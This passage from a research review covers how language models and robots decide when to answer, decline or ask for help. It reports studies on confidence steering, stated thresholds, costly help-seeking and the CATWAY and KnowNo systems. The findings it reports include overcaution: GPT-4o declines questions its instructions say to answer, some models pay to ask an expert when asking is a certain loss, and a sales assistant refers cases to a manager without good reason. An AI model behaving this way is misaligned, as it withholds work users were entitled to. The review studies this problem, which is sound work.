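To test for a causal effect, the researchers averaged Gemma's internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls both confidence and declining. But the researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing Gemma's confidence in its best answer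 with its confidence in the option to decline, so the difference in activity may also contain a direct tendency to decline.

In a final experiment, the instructions stated a threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues propose. Higher thresholds made all four models decline more often, and DeepSeek followed the thresholds most closely on average. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline when the stated threshold was 76%. For GPT-4o, the corresponding threshold was 46%, so it often declined questions the instructions told it to answer. Raising the stated threshold by 10 points raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1 point, so an instruction to answer only when 90% sure does not give 90% accuracy.

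### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

To decide whether to ask for help, a model must also judge the helper and the penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 four-option questions. The models could answer or consult an expert. A right answer from either earned 1 point, but consulting the expert subtracted a fixed amount from the score, plus a penalty for waiting. The study had 54 conditions, which combined three levels of expert accuracy, three fixed deductions and six waiting penalties.

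With these scores, Chow's cost rule is to ask when

confidence < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge

A model should ask an expert for help when its confidence is below 70% if the expert is right 80% of the time and charges no fee, and waiting carries a penalty of 0.1. You et al. measured confidence separately from label probabilities and corrected it with temperature scaling, after which the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.8% and 5.9%.

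Each model asked for help more often on questions where it was less confident. With no waiting charge, the models asked about 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. But the expert's accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4 and +6 percentage points, whereas the rule implies a rise of 42 to 72 points.

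At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored −0.5 points or less even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0. Asking was therefore a mistake however unsure the model was, but the seven models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a smaller check on 46 models, including some commercial ones, 16 asked in clearly more than half of such trials.

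The models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when they had to work out the better action from the accuracies and the cost, they chose correctly in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Giving them the two expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. On real questions, however, a table of scores in the prompt usually made the models' own answers less accurate.

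You and colleagues then compared the models' decisions about when to ask with those of a program that applied the rule. On 2,000 trivia questions, eight models either answered or requested an answer from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. With all the answers held fixed, the program's decisions earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' did.

A simpler program used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. It gained 0.185 to 0.276 points, so confidence on individual questions added nothing. This experiment used the confidence that models stated, and one model stated the same confidence for every question. A signal that ranked errors better might have helped, but an operator should check that confidence beats average accuracy before building a system that relies on it.

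Fine-tuning reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions with similar point penalties. It also made the models less consistent between conditions in which asking had the same expected score. The main experiment used seven small models with reasoning switched off, and the "expert" was only a stated accuracy rate, so the study does not measure how larger models behave when they can reason first or when the expert is a real person.

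Liu and Du's sales assistant also uses a program outside the model to decide when to ask, by comparing label probabilities with thresholds chosen for an error rate of 10% on validation cases. Of 1,512 simulated decisions, fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% to a manager, the assistant settled 38.0%, and a salesperson had to decide 19.5%. In the cases it settled, the assistant was right on 89.4% of its commitment decisions, close to the target, but a simple pricing formula did equally well on them. The assistant made fewer commitments that later fell below the minimum profit margin (2.6%, against 4.5% for the formula), but it did so by referring 53 of the cases counted as settled to the manager, only 11 of them with good reason.

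### Fifty steps at 99%

A model that carries out a task takes many actions in a row, such as opening files, changing them and sending the result. Suppose each action is right 99% of the time and the task needs 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

0.99 to the power 50 = 60.5%

A threshold that keeps each step's error rate at 1% therefore leaves an error in about four tasks in ten. For 95% of tasks to be completed without an error, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

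Errors in a real task are seldom independent. If one misunderstanding ruins several steps at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed. With 99% accuracy at every step, the share of tasks without an error can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. A model may also notice and repair a mistake, or an early mistake may make later steps harder. The error rate per step doesn't show which of these happens, so an operator has to count failures over whole tasks. The 3,000 error-free cases behind a claim of less than 0.1% errors must be 3,000 whole tasks, however many steps each one has.

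Requests for help add up too. A model that asks at 5% of its steps will ask an average of 2.5 times in a 50-step task, and if the requests are independent, it will finish only 8% of such tasks without asking. Lowering the confidence threshold for every step would reduce interruptions but let more errors through. It makes more sense for the model to ask before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and to proceed without asking when it can easily reverse a step.

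### Robots that ask

An instruction can allow several reasonable actions. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three types of bolt. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses a language model to score the possible actions. As Derner describes it, a conformal method then keeps the plausible ones. The robot acts if one action remains and asks a person if more than one does. It may therefore ask about two good options even when the model is not confused about either.

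Derner's own system, CATWAY, also allows the robot to refuse. Before every action, it estimates the probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It then chooses the response with the lowest expected loss, using costs that the operator can change:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
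| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be impossible, acting has an expected loss of 0.3 and asking has 1.0, so the robot acts. If the instruction is instead 10% likely to be unsafe, acting has an expected loss of 2.0 and asking has 1.1, so the robot asks. The robot is 90% confident that the instruction is clear in both cases, but acting on an unsafe instruction is a worse mistake than acting on an impossible one.

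The probabilities come from ten repeated classifications and the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, impossibility and risk. Derner fitted the formula that combines them on 432 household instructions. Agreement among the classifications was too coarse without the ratings. For one model, ten "clear" classifications out of ten gave only an 86% chance that the instruction was clear, with the remaining 14% spread over the other three conditions. The expected loss was then about 1.3 for acting and 1.0 for asking, so the robot asked about every clear instruction.

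Derner tested three current small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. He compared CATWAY with a variant of KnowNo's rule based on ten votes, and with the models' own decisions. These are the average losses per instruction:

| Instructions | CATWAY | Variant of KnowNo's rule | Model told the costs | Model not told the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.277 | 0.399 | 0.573 | 0.827 |
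| Two new types of robot | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.173 | 0.308 |
| Smart home, from another team | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.187 | 0.402 |

Telling a model the costs helped, but a program that applied them did better on average. Part of this advantage may come from the labelled household instructions, which the models alone did not have. Outside the household set, CATWAY was not significantly better than the variant of KnowNo's rule. It also needed eleven answers from the model for each decision instead of one.

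CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model settings. For a single setting, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%. The models that were not told the costs carried out only one unsafe instruction across all six settings, so most of the reduction in cost must have come from avoiding other mistakes. But CATWAY asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% for those models, and acted at once on only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92%. All of these were decisions about written descriptions of scenes, and no robot acted on them.
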